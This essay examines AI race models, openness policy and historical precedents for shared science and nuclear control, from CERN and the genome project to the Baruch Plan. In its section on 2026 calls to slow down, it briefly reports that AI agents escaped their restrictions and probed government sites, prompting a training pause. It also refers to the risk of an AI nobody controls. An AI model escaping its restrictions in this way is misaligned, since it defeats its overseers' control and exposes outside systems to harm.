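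Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail in cases where sharing knowledge with it works. A laggard that accepts payments falls further behind until it can't credibly threaten to race, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that expects this will resume research before that point, and a leader that expects the laggard to do so has no reason to start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard's threat credible. Under other assumptions, payments work and sharing doesn't. The agreement can survive without perfect monitoring. It holds for some parameter values even if the laggard can do research in secret, and for some even if the leader can hide discoveries.

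Stafford and Trager take a more favourable view of information than Armstrong and colleagues because, in a continuing relationship, each side can make its cooperation conditional on what it knows of its rival's conduct. In a single race, a team uses knowledge of a rival's position mainly to judge how much safety it must sacrifice to win. Stafford and Trager also doubt that anyone yet knows exactly which steps would win an AI race. The basic model produces its most alarming results only when teams have this knowledge.

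The historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The pact in the model is just as unequal, because the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The pact also requires that the leader can stop sharing. If a public laboratory publishes everything, a state that races receives the same benefits as one that holds back, so the laboratory has nothing to offer in return for restraint. Sharing through an API would let the laboratory withdraw access from states that race, but customers who can only use an AI model learn less about how to build one, so the gap might widen as it does with payments.

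### When publication helps defenders

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short run, because more people can use and improve existing techniques. In the long run, publishing code and scientific results could narrow the leader's advantage. For example, a leader that is twelve months ahead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first. If publication reduces its lead to three months, it would lose the race by spending those six months on safety.

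But narrower leads make it harder for one group to dominate everyone else. Bostrom distinguished the problem of controlling an AI from the political problem of who controls it. Openness about capabilities may worsen the first problem while easing the second. Bostrom was more confident that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is beneficial. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe would make an exception for safety methods that are just good enough to encourage deployment.

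Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the misuse of published research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a remedy exists, and how quickly the remedy can spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because attackers may already know of it and the manufacturer can send a repair to millions of computers once it has written one.

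A simplified calculation shows how these factors combine. Let *q* be the probability that attackers already know of a flaw, *T* the time it would otherwise remain unrepaired, and *t* the time a repair takes after publication. If attacks do the same damage per month in either case, publication is better when

*t* < *qT*.

If a flaw would last twelve months and there is a one-in-four chance that attackers know of it, the expected exposure to attacks under secrecy, *qT*, is three months, so publication is better if a repair takes one month. If a method of making a virus more contagious would remain usable for ten years and there is a 1 percent chance that attackers have it, *qT* is 1.2 months. Developing a vaccine and giving it to most of the population would take far longer, so publishing the method would do more harm than good, even though it would help some vaccine researchers.

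Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed the presumption in favour of disclosure from computer security, where it is often right. The presumption suits some AI research, such as a model that finds software flaws and so can help people repair them. It suits a method for imitating voices less well, because no patch can fix how millions of people respond to a phone call. A common compromise in computer security is to tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish later. A public laboratory could likewise give defenders a head start, although it would have to decide who counts as a defender, and the benefit would have to be estimated from measured misuse rather than theory.

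### Calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the rule *s* = Δ/*e*, under which a leader's caution is proportional to its lead. The actual policy is less stark than the rule, since Anthropic still undertakes to publish reports on risk.

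Calls for collective restraint followed. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

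The models suggest that evaluators could intensify the race by revealing that two companies are almost level, while confirming that each company is keeping its promises would provide the information that makes conditional cooperation possible. Evaluators could therefore report on compliance and keep capabilities confidential, though rivals may learn about capabilities from released products anyway.

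Governments have been less receptive. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that expects others to break it has little reason to comply.

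In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had escaped their restrictions, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Its rivals had not agreed to stop, so the pause fits the basic model poorly. Companies evidently have reasons for caution that the model omits, such as the damage an accident does to the company that causes it.

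### One project and concentrated power

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States could lose a race with China, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. They doubt that China is racing yet. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and trace much of the talk of a race to American companies and politicians. But if Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing, they may feel forced to join.

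They put more hope in joint safety research than in a single international project, which would face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. No state wants its rivals to lose control of an AI, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that better safety can increase risk. Whether a method should be shared depends on how good it is. A method that reliably keeps an AI under control is worth giving to anyone, but it may not be worth sharing if it makes a dangerous system look tolerable.

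Others would rather see one country win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could spend part of its lead on safety. The basic model partly supports him, because in it a leader with a larger lead is more careful. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on the government wanting to spend its lead on safety and on China not attacking before the race ends. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

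That last objection applies to any single project, including a jointly governed one. Race models can't assess it, because they assign a working AI the same value whatever the winner does with it. Suppose a race carries a 20 percent risk of a disastrous accident and a 5 percent risk that somebody uses the technology to seize power. If a single project cut the accident risk to 5 percent but raised the seizure risk to 25 percent, the total would rise from 25 to 30 percent. If giving each of several governments a veto over deployment kept the seizure risk to 10 percent, the total would be 15 percent and the merger would be worthwhile. This result depends on whether the governments could actually block deployment, which a formal model can only assume.

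A single project would also lose the benefits of competition. Separate teams can try different approaches and find faults in one another's work, whereas a monopoly's own staff may be the only people able to judge its safety claims. A joint project could set up rival teams internally, but they would answer to the same council. The project would also have to keep outsiders from racing, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

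Supporters of a single project can answer that a race may also produce a monopoly, under one company or state. If the first developer to succeed would dominate the rest, joint control is better than control by the winner. The objection that a single project concentrates power is stronger if the technology would otherwise remain spread among several developers. The narrow gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 suggests that no developer had yet gained a decisive lead.

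## Case histories of open civilian science

Supporters of shared public development most often cite CERN and the Human Genome Project. Both involved several countries, published their results and achieved their goals. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme, began with similar ambitions but have had more difficulty.

### How CERN began

CERN's own history, *Origins*, traces the laboratory to "a handful of visionary scientists" who wanted to rebuild European physics after the Second World War. The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal in December 1949, and a UNESCO conference in Florence took the idea further in June 1950. Twelve countries founded the laboratory in 1954, including Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and communist Yugoslavia.

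In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, the historian John Krige (2004) presents the Florence episode as American foreign policy. The American physicist Isidor Rabi had the State Department's authorisation when he proposed a resolution calling for shared research centres in Western Europe. Washington wanted West Germany to recover inside institutions that would constrain it, and a joint laboratory would revive German physics while keeping it away from weapons. The United States also depended on European science. In 1952 Alan Waterman, who ran the US National Science Foundation, said that radar, the atomic bomb and jet aircraft all rested on discoveries made abroad and openly published. An international laboratory would also let American scientists learn through ordinary conversation how good their Soviet colleagues were.

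Rabi's choice of equipment is the part of CERN's history most relevant to dual-use technology. Many Europeans hoped for a nuclear reactor as well as an accelerator, since Brookhaven, the American laboratory Rabi took as his model, had both. Rabi firmly opposed a reactor because he expected governments to put national interests and private dealings with Washington ahead of any shared laboratory that had one. *CERN's Early History Revisited* (Krige, 2005), a reply to critics, adds that a reactor would have excluded Germany. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), an essay by another historian, likewise finds that the founders avoided military and industrial applications so that governments would agree to pay. A giant accelerator had almost no military use and cost more than any one European country would spend.

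The two accounts are compatible, and Krige says he did not mean to reassign the credit. But his version changes what CERN is evidence for, because the founders left out the dual-use part of nuclear physics before agreeing to share the rest. A "CERN for AI" that trained frontier models would be closer to the reactor laboratory that Rabi thought would fail.

### Votes, money and publication

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) states that the laboratory shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Every member state must accept an amendment in writing, so a single government can block any attempt to drop either rule. However, no member state has to share information if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

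Each CERN member state has one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. Contributions depend on national income, and the council revises them every three years. A budget passes if two thirds of the states voting approve it. With CERN's twelve founding members, eight states could pass a budget over the objections of the four that paid the most. A state that falls far enough behind on its payments loses its vote. States that join late must contribute to equipment the others have already bought, which reduces the incentive to wait while others pay.

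An equal vote at CERN is of little use to a country whose scientists can't use the laboratory. In the late 1950s, some members had no university group working in nuclear physics. Shells and Pebbles describes how CERN trained these countries' scientists and lent them instruments from the early 1960s. This also gave CERN more users.

CERN's stable funding came with a hard limit. Schopper (2015), in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, recalls his time as director-general in the 1980s, when CERN built the LEP collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel. The members approved LEP in 1981 on condition that it fit within a constant total budget, lower than what CERN had been spending. In return, they let managers move money freely between construction and running costs. The managers' slogan was "time is our contingency". When water broke into the tunnel, LEP fell about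 a year behind and CERN absorbed the cost. CERN also closed other machines, some of them unique, and borrowed from its own pension fund. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which replaced LEP in the same tunnel, had to meet much the same conditions.

CERN could accept the delay because it had no competitor, but a public AI laboratory that handled overruns this way might find that companies had already released something better.

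Visitors do most of CERN's research. In 2015 it had about 11,000 outside users and a staff of 2,300, of whom only about 100 were research physicists. A study by the economist Massimo Florio and colleagues, discussed by Schopper, put the benefits of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at 16.4 billion euros and its cost at 13.5 billion. About two thirds of the benefits came from training students and from technical know-how that passed to suppliers and software users. Scientific publications made up less than 2 percent. Schopper thinks this figure badly understates the value of the science, and he points out that the study charged the LHC with only a tenth of CERN's general costs. Charging it with three quarters would add several billion euros to the cost, enough to cancel the surplus. If the proportions are roughly right, much of the measurable benefit came from building the machine, and a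 laboratory that published less could have produced some of it too.

### The World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web at CERN, although it was not part of the laboratory's physics programme. On 30 April 1993, CERN put the basic browser, the server and the code library in the public domain. *CERN’s ultimate act of openness*, a 2019 article in the magazine CERN Courier, suggests that the release followed from the CERN Convention's rule on publication, which had made openness a habit.

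By late 1993 there were more than 500 web servers, and the Web made up 1 percent of internet traffic, according to CERN, which says the release had an immediate effect. The release was probably not the only cause of the growth, since Mosaic, a free browser that was much easier to use, came out the same year. But Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, lost ground after the university announced that it would charge some users for its server software.

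Because CERN had put the software in the public domain, anyone could turn it into a proprietary product. According to CERN's *Licensing the Web*, the laboratory kept the copyright to the next version, in November 1994, and gave everyone a permanent right to use and change the code. It later preferred *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A duty to publish therefore does not determine the licence terms, which CERN took several years to settle.

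The 1994 version was also the last Web software that CERN released. Berners-Lee had left that summer to found a standards body at MIT, and the Convention confines CERN to particle physics and closely related work. The Web is good evidence for open release but weaker evidence that public money can steer a technology, because the governments that paid for it had funded CERN to do physics.

### The end of cooperation with Russia

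Soviet scientists began working with CERN in 1955, through a research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Russian institutes later helped to build the LHC and its detectors, one of which contains brass from melted-down naval shells. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council decided in December 2023 to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus. The Russian agreement ended on 30 November 2024, but CERN kept its separate agreement with the institute at Dubna.

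In *A Science4Peace initiative*, the physicists Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024) protest that the decision shuts Russian scientists out of data and equipment they helped create. They also expect other countries to hesitate to invest in a laboratory that might later exclude them. The protest gives only one side, and the governments had to weigh these objections against the problems with cooperating with a state that was waging war on a European neighbour.

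Russia's exclusion shows a limit to Elliot Jones's claim that CERN's legal form insulates it from politics. The Convention forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but the council consists of government delegates. Russia had paid for equipment but had no vote because it was not a member state. Exclusion stops Russian physicists from taking part in CERN's work, but they can still read what it publishes, because an open laboratory can withhold little besides participation.

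### The Human Genome Project and the Bermuda rules

The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched the Human Genome Project in 1990. It took 13 years and cost about 3 billion dollars, according to *Haunting the Human Genome Project*, a 2024 Undark investigation. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China took part, but the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, according to calculations in *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

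In February 1996 the leading scientists and funders met in Bermuda to agree on how to share their data. A 1991 policy had given American laboratories six months to release theirs. The Bermuda Principles, summarised in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, put all human sequence from large publicly minded centres in the public domain and called for its release as soon as possible. Some centres would automatically post stretches of more than 1,000 bases (the "letters" of DNA) every day. The stated aim was to stop any centre from gaining a privileged position in exploiting the genome.

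Maxson Jones and colleagues trace the idea of daily release to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had found that early sharing helped laboratories catch errors and coordinate their work, and they argued for doing the same with human DNA. Worries about gene patents gave others a further reason to agree.

The Principles were only an agreement among the people at the meeting, who knew that national laws might prevent some centres from following them. Funders enforced them through their own policies. In April 1997 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the branch of the NIH responsible for the project, called on its large sequencing centres to release stretches of 2,000 bases or more within 24 hours. Other funders had formal policies by early 1998. Germany, France and Japan had existing or planned rules on publicly funded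 data that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

A second meeting in Bermuda, in 1997, gave laboratories a further incentive to release data. A centre could reserve a region of the genome for up to a year, but its reservations could total only about three times what it had released in the previous year. A centre that had released 5 million bases could reserve about 15 million, so a centre that withheld its data could reserve little. Because the data went into public databases, everyone could also see which centres were falling behind.

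Requiring scientists to release data was easier than ensuring they got credit for it. Those who posted data daily risked seeing someone else publish the analysis first. From 2000 the NHGRI let them reserve the right to publish first on a whole genome, but by 2002 other researchers were disputing any such limit. NHGRI (2003) proposed to release the data without restrictions and rely on users to cite the producers and respect their interest in publishing. It accepted that some users would not do so.

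### The race with Celera and the donors' consent

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome by 2001 at a fraction of the public project's cost. That September the public project moved its planned finish from 2005 to 2003 and promised a draft by 2001. Both sides announced their progress at the White House in June 2000 and published in February 2001.

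The public genome project, which moved faster because of competition from Celera, ensured that no company would control the only copy of the genome. Celera also benefited from the project's openness, since it used the public data in its own assembly. Celera restricted the use of its results, and economists later measured how much those restrictions hindered other researchers.

The hurry affected the Human Genome Project's DNA donors. In 1997 twenty volunteers gave blood at the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, New York. Researchers told them in the consent form that they expected no more than 10 percent of the published sequence to come from any one donor. In the 2001 draft, about 74 percent came from a single anonymous man, known as RP11. His DNA still makes up more than 70 percent of the most widely used reference genomes.

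Undark reconstructed the decision from more than 100 emails, letters and other documents. In September 1998 Francis Collins, who led the NHGRI, wrote to colleagues that the 10 percent wording made him uneasy. The next month he discussed it on a call with the chairman of Roswell Park's ethics board, and days later the board voted unanimously against trying to find the ten male donors and ask them again. Its reasons included the risk to RP11's anonymity and the medical harm delay could cause. Collins says he put no pressure on the board and that the main obstacle was combining many people's DNA. Waterston and several other participants recall having no time to prepare more samples if they wanted to keep up with Celera.

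Consent was even weaker for some of the project's earlier DNA. One sample came from the body of a 19-year-old whose family had donated it to science but had not specifically agreed to this use. Most of the experts Undark consulted doubted that RP11 had suffered concrete harm, though several rejected the board's reasoning. The public project resembled the teams in the race models that give up some precautions because they fear losing. Daily release also made the mistake almost impossible to undo, because copies of RP11's sequence are now found throughout biology.

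### From open release to managed access

The Bermuda Principles covered one composite genome. Geneticists then began to compare the DNA and medical records of thousands of patients, and open release became harder to justify. The NIH therefore opened a database called dbGaP in 2006. Researchers who want individual records must apply, explain their purpose and promise not to identify anybody. Anyone could still see averages for a whole study, such as how often each genetic variant occurred among its patients.

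In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that even averages could give people away. Suppose an employer has a DNA sample from a job applicant and wants to know whether she took part in a study of patients with a mental illness. For each variant, the employer calculates

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|,

where *Y* is the applicant's own value, *P* is the average in the general population and *M* is the average in the study. *D* is positive when she is closer to the study's average than to the population's. If she took part, her DNA has pulled the study's average very slightly towards her. The effect on one variant is too small to notice, but over hundreds of thousands of variants the differences add up to a clear answer.

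The NIH moved the averages behind the same application process that year. It made most of them public again in 2018, after concluding that the benefit outweighed the risk for all but sensitive studies. The reference genome remained open throughout. Genetics now has different rules for different data, and these were tightened and later loosened as the evidence changed. But a funder can restrict only its own copy, so the NIH could not recall averages that people had downloaded before 2008.

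### ITER

ITER, a machine under construction in southern France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion can release far more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The project's members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 percent.

Members make about nine tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, because each wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. Europe and Japan shared the work on the main magnets, and Europe and South Korea shared the work on the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas. ITER's managers had limited power over these suppliers, which worked for national agencies that answered to their own governments. An outside review criticised this arrangement in 2013, and a new director-general, Bernard Bigot,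 got more authority in 2015. By then, as Schopper notes, the cost had tripled since 2007 and the start of operation had slipped from 2016 to perhaps 2023.

Sections of the vessel also did not fit together precisely enough to weld as planned, and cooling pipes cracked. In July 2024 ITER announced a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039, four years later than previously planned. It estimated the additional cost at about 5 billion euros. Some of this delay came from the pandemic and the difficulty of building such a machine for the first time, so the form of governance explains only part of it.

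Contributions in kind have worked at CERN. The detectors for LEP cost about 500 million euros, of which CERN paid about 15 percent, and outside laboratories supplied much of the equipment. But CERN built the accelerator, appointed a technical coordinator for each detector and could refuse a proposal. The physicists who made the parts also needed them for their own research. LEP had four separate detectors, so a failure in one would have left three working, whereas ITER is a single machine in which every large part has to fit. Computing time, which the governments behind the EFAI laboratory may contribute, is easier to combine than magnets, although a large training run still needs many closely connected chips.

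Too little sharing can also cause a project to fail. In the 1980s the United States looked for foreign partners for the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator in Texas. Schopper, who took part in the talks, asked whether the partners could still discuss its design. The head of the American delegation replied that the president had decided to build it and that the partners could join or leave. The Europeans and Japanese ended the negotiations, and Congress cancelled the project in 1993.

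### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of more than a billion euros over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. Many of his colleagues thought neuroscientists knew far too little about the brain to attempt this.

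The dispute over the Human Brain Project became public in July 2014, after its leaders dropped research on cognition from the core programme. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening a boycott. They objected to the project's narrow aims and to its management, because a small group set the direction and also had a stake in how the money was divided. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project replaced its three-person executive with a broader board, and most of its work shifted from simulating a brain to building atlases, databases and computing tools that other scientists could use.

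The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced a research platform, EBRAINS, and some well-regarded maps of the brain, but no simulation of a whole human brain. The project probably survived because its original goal was dropped in the reform, so it is hard to say whether it succeeded.

### Conditions that recur

Outsiders could check whether CERN and the genome project had met their goals. CERN's Convention specifies accelerators by their energy, and the genome laboratories agreed on a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases for most of the sequence. Neuroscientists disputed the Human Brain Project's goal. "Keeping up with the frontier" would be an awkward goal for a public AI laboratory because it depends on what companies do next.

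CERN's publication rule required little sacrifice because the commercial value of particle physics was remote. In the genome project, companies wanted patents on genes, and three of the participating countries had rules that conflicted with daily data release. The project stayed open because two funders paid for nearly everything and were willing to insist on openness. Commercially, AI is closer to the genome than to particle physics, and a laboratory with many equal funders might find it harder to insist on openness.

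Both projects also had reliable funding for many years, though at CERN this meant doing less other work. ITER has a checkable goal, a distant commercial payoff and long-term commitments from its members, but it is due to start about 18 years later than originally planned, so these conditions may be necessary but aren't enough. CERN's managers also had real authority over the central machine, while ITER's did not in its early years.

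### The limits of success stories

A list of conditions drawn from famous successes can mislead even if every entry is accurate. For example, if 80 of 100 joint research projects have a clear goal, and 16 of those succeed along with 4 of the other 20, then 80 percent of the successes have a clear goal. A historian who studied only the successes might think that clear goals made projects succeed, even though one project in five succeeded in each group. ITER, the Super Collider and the Human Brain Project help to correct this bias, but they are well known too. Projects that governments discussed but never funded leave much less of a record.

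These histories also can't show what would have happened without the public projects. Celera would probably still have sequenced most of the genome, but more slowly, because it used the public data. A company would have been less likely to build the LHC.

These cases offer the least evidence for the claim that shared governance restrains harm. None of the projects produced a ready weapon, so their governing bodies never had to decide whether to release one. CERN's founders had excluded reactors. The genome project sequenced the DNA of humans, yeast, a worm, a fruit fly, a mouse and the common gut bacterium *E. coli*, and its main risks were to donors' privacy. The nearest thing to evidence on weapons is Waterman's remark about radar and the atomic bomb. It suggests that open basic research can have military consequences years later, and that the country best equipped to apply it may gain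 the most, wherever the research was done.

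## Case histories of technologies with military uses

Governments began to discuss how to share nuclear energy after it had been used to build a weapon. They considered joint ownership but settled for inspection. They have also opened military systems to civilians, run a satellite network together, and argued over whether to publish a method for making an influenza virus more contagious.

### An international owner for atomic energy

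In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official, for a plan to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, who had headed a public power agency, chaired the board of consultants that wrote it. The board's leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous part of the industry.

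A uranium mine or a reactor can be used for power or for bombs, so an inspector who finds one must work out what its owner intends. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that only an international Authority be allowed to own uranium and thorium mines, refineries, stockpiles, the plants that separate uranium for bombs, and the reactors that make plutonium. Any other uranium mine would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if some other material became dangerous. States and companies could run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power, all under licence. The reactor fuel would be "denatured" to make it useless for weapons, which later turned out to be technically impossible.

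The Authority's own scientists would do much of the inspecting. An engineer who visits a power station to advise on its design learns more about it than someone who comes only to look for violations. The consultants also doubted that an agency that only did inspections could attract capable staff.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied more heavily on joint development as a means of control than any other proposal of the time. For the plan to work, its proposed Atomic Development Authority had to stay at the frontier of atomic research, because it couldn't recognise the misuse of techniques it didn't understand. Uranium also had to remain indispensable. The report concedes that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

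The Authority would have had no army. To protect members against a state that broke the agreement, it would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain much by seizing those on its own territory. But this would also have given each host a head start on building a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal at the United Nations, estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants. But everyone would notice a seizure, while a secret programme might go undetected.

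Baruch presented his version in a June 1946 speech, *The Baruch Plan*. It kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, calls enforcement his one major change, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, identify others. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with his own plan.

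| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the mines | The Authority | Mostly private firms, with international oversight | States, as before |
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | States, as before |
| Who punishes violators | Not specified | The United Nations, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of a staged transfer | Once controls are working | Within three months |

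Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, both unknown to Washington, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal them immediately. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States without any inspection. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous".

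Stalin later allowed his diplomats to propose inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from his personal archive, cautions that he may not have wanted an agreement. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposals went no further because of the prospect of a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

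The public argument over the veto was partly a distraction. *Faces to the Sun*, a Time report from that June, describes delegates privately dismissing the veto clause as "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's approval.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the locations of Soviet plants, which American bombers could then target. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had made a more accurate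 forecast in 1944, when they advised that others could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have produced an agreement. They think that would have required very different conditions, such as equal military strength on both sides. Baruch's plan postponed most of the sharing until controls were in place, unlike the pact Stafford and Trager modelled. Nobody tried joint ownership, so this case doesn't prove that it would have failed in operation. But it was very hard to start once one state had the weapon and its rival was racing to build one.

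### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Britain and the Soviet Union already had bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, but governments gave it little uranium and preferred to deal with one another directly. It came to provide mainly technical help and *safeguards*, the inspections and accounts used to check whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under this arrangement states own the dangerous plants, which is what Lilienthal's board had wanted to avoid.

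Early exporters of nuclear technology set few conditions. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes but did not have to accept inspections. American laboratories trained Indian scientists, and the United States had published the method for extracting plutonium from used fuel. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS and described the explosion as peaceful. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and on what terms.

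The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. India never joined. Iraq was a member, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at a complex where they had been checking declared material. In response, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

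Nuclear weapons have spread less than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspection is part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend allies, which reduced their need for bombs of their own.

### Civilian help and weapons programmes

In "Spreading Temptation" (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether peaceful nuclear assistance spread weapons. He compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 and analysed the data by country and year. After accounting for factors such as industrial capacity and security threats, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely both to start a nuclear weapons programme and to acquire a weapon, especially if they were also involved in military disputes. Fuhrmann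 argues that assistance trains people and lowers the cost of a bomb, which makes leaders more confident that they could build one.

In "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017), Nicholas Miller compared countries that had power reactors, or were building them, with countries that had none, and found no significant difference in how likely they were to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that power stations increase a country's technical ability but also attract attention and make the country dependent on foreign fuel and equipment. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon suspected weapons work, partly by threatening to withhold supplies and loans for their power stations.

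These findings are less contradictory than they appear, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of all kinds and Miller counted power programmes. CIRUS was a research reactor, and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever having a nuclear power station. "Importing the Bomb" (Kroenig 2009) looked only at the most sensitive assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and found that its recipients were much more likely to acquire weapons. The type of assistance exporters provide may therefore matter more than whether they provide any.

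Both studies also have trouble separating cause from effect. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to seek civilian help, and its secret intentions don't appear in a dataset. There are also few cases, since only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons and about twenty have seriously tried. Suppose equal numbers of countries did and didn't receive substantial aid, and 10 of the aided countries and 5 of the others started weapons programmes. Aid would seem to double the risk. If historians then found that 3 of the 10 had decided on a bomb before the aid arrived, the count would be 7 with prior aid and 8 without, and the effect would vanish. The evidence is enough to rule out the idea that civilian sharing is always harmless, but not to estimate the harm reliably.

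For a shared AI laboratory, it is useful to distinguish products from the ability to make them. A country that receives finished reactor fuel depends on its supplier, while one that learns to enrich uranium does not. Giving a member state access to an AI model through an API is like supplying fuel, and training its engineers to build frontier models is like teaching it to enrich uranium. A laboratory that brings together researchers from many countries would find it hard to provide API access without also teaching those researchers how to build the models.

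### Leaks from shared projects

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and later worked on its atomic research. In 1944 he went to Los Alamos with the British team that had joined the Manhattan Project. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. He gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

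In a joint laboratory, one partner's mistake can expose everybody's secrets. If each of seven governments had an independent 5 percent chance of clearing a spy, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 30 percent. The usual answer is for the laboratory to vet people itself and give them only the information they need. Excluding foreigners from Los Alamos would not have stopped all the leaks to the Soviet Union, because two Americans, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed on secrets.

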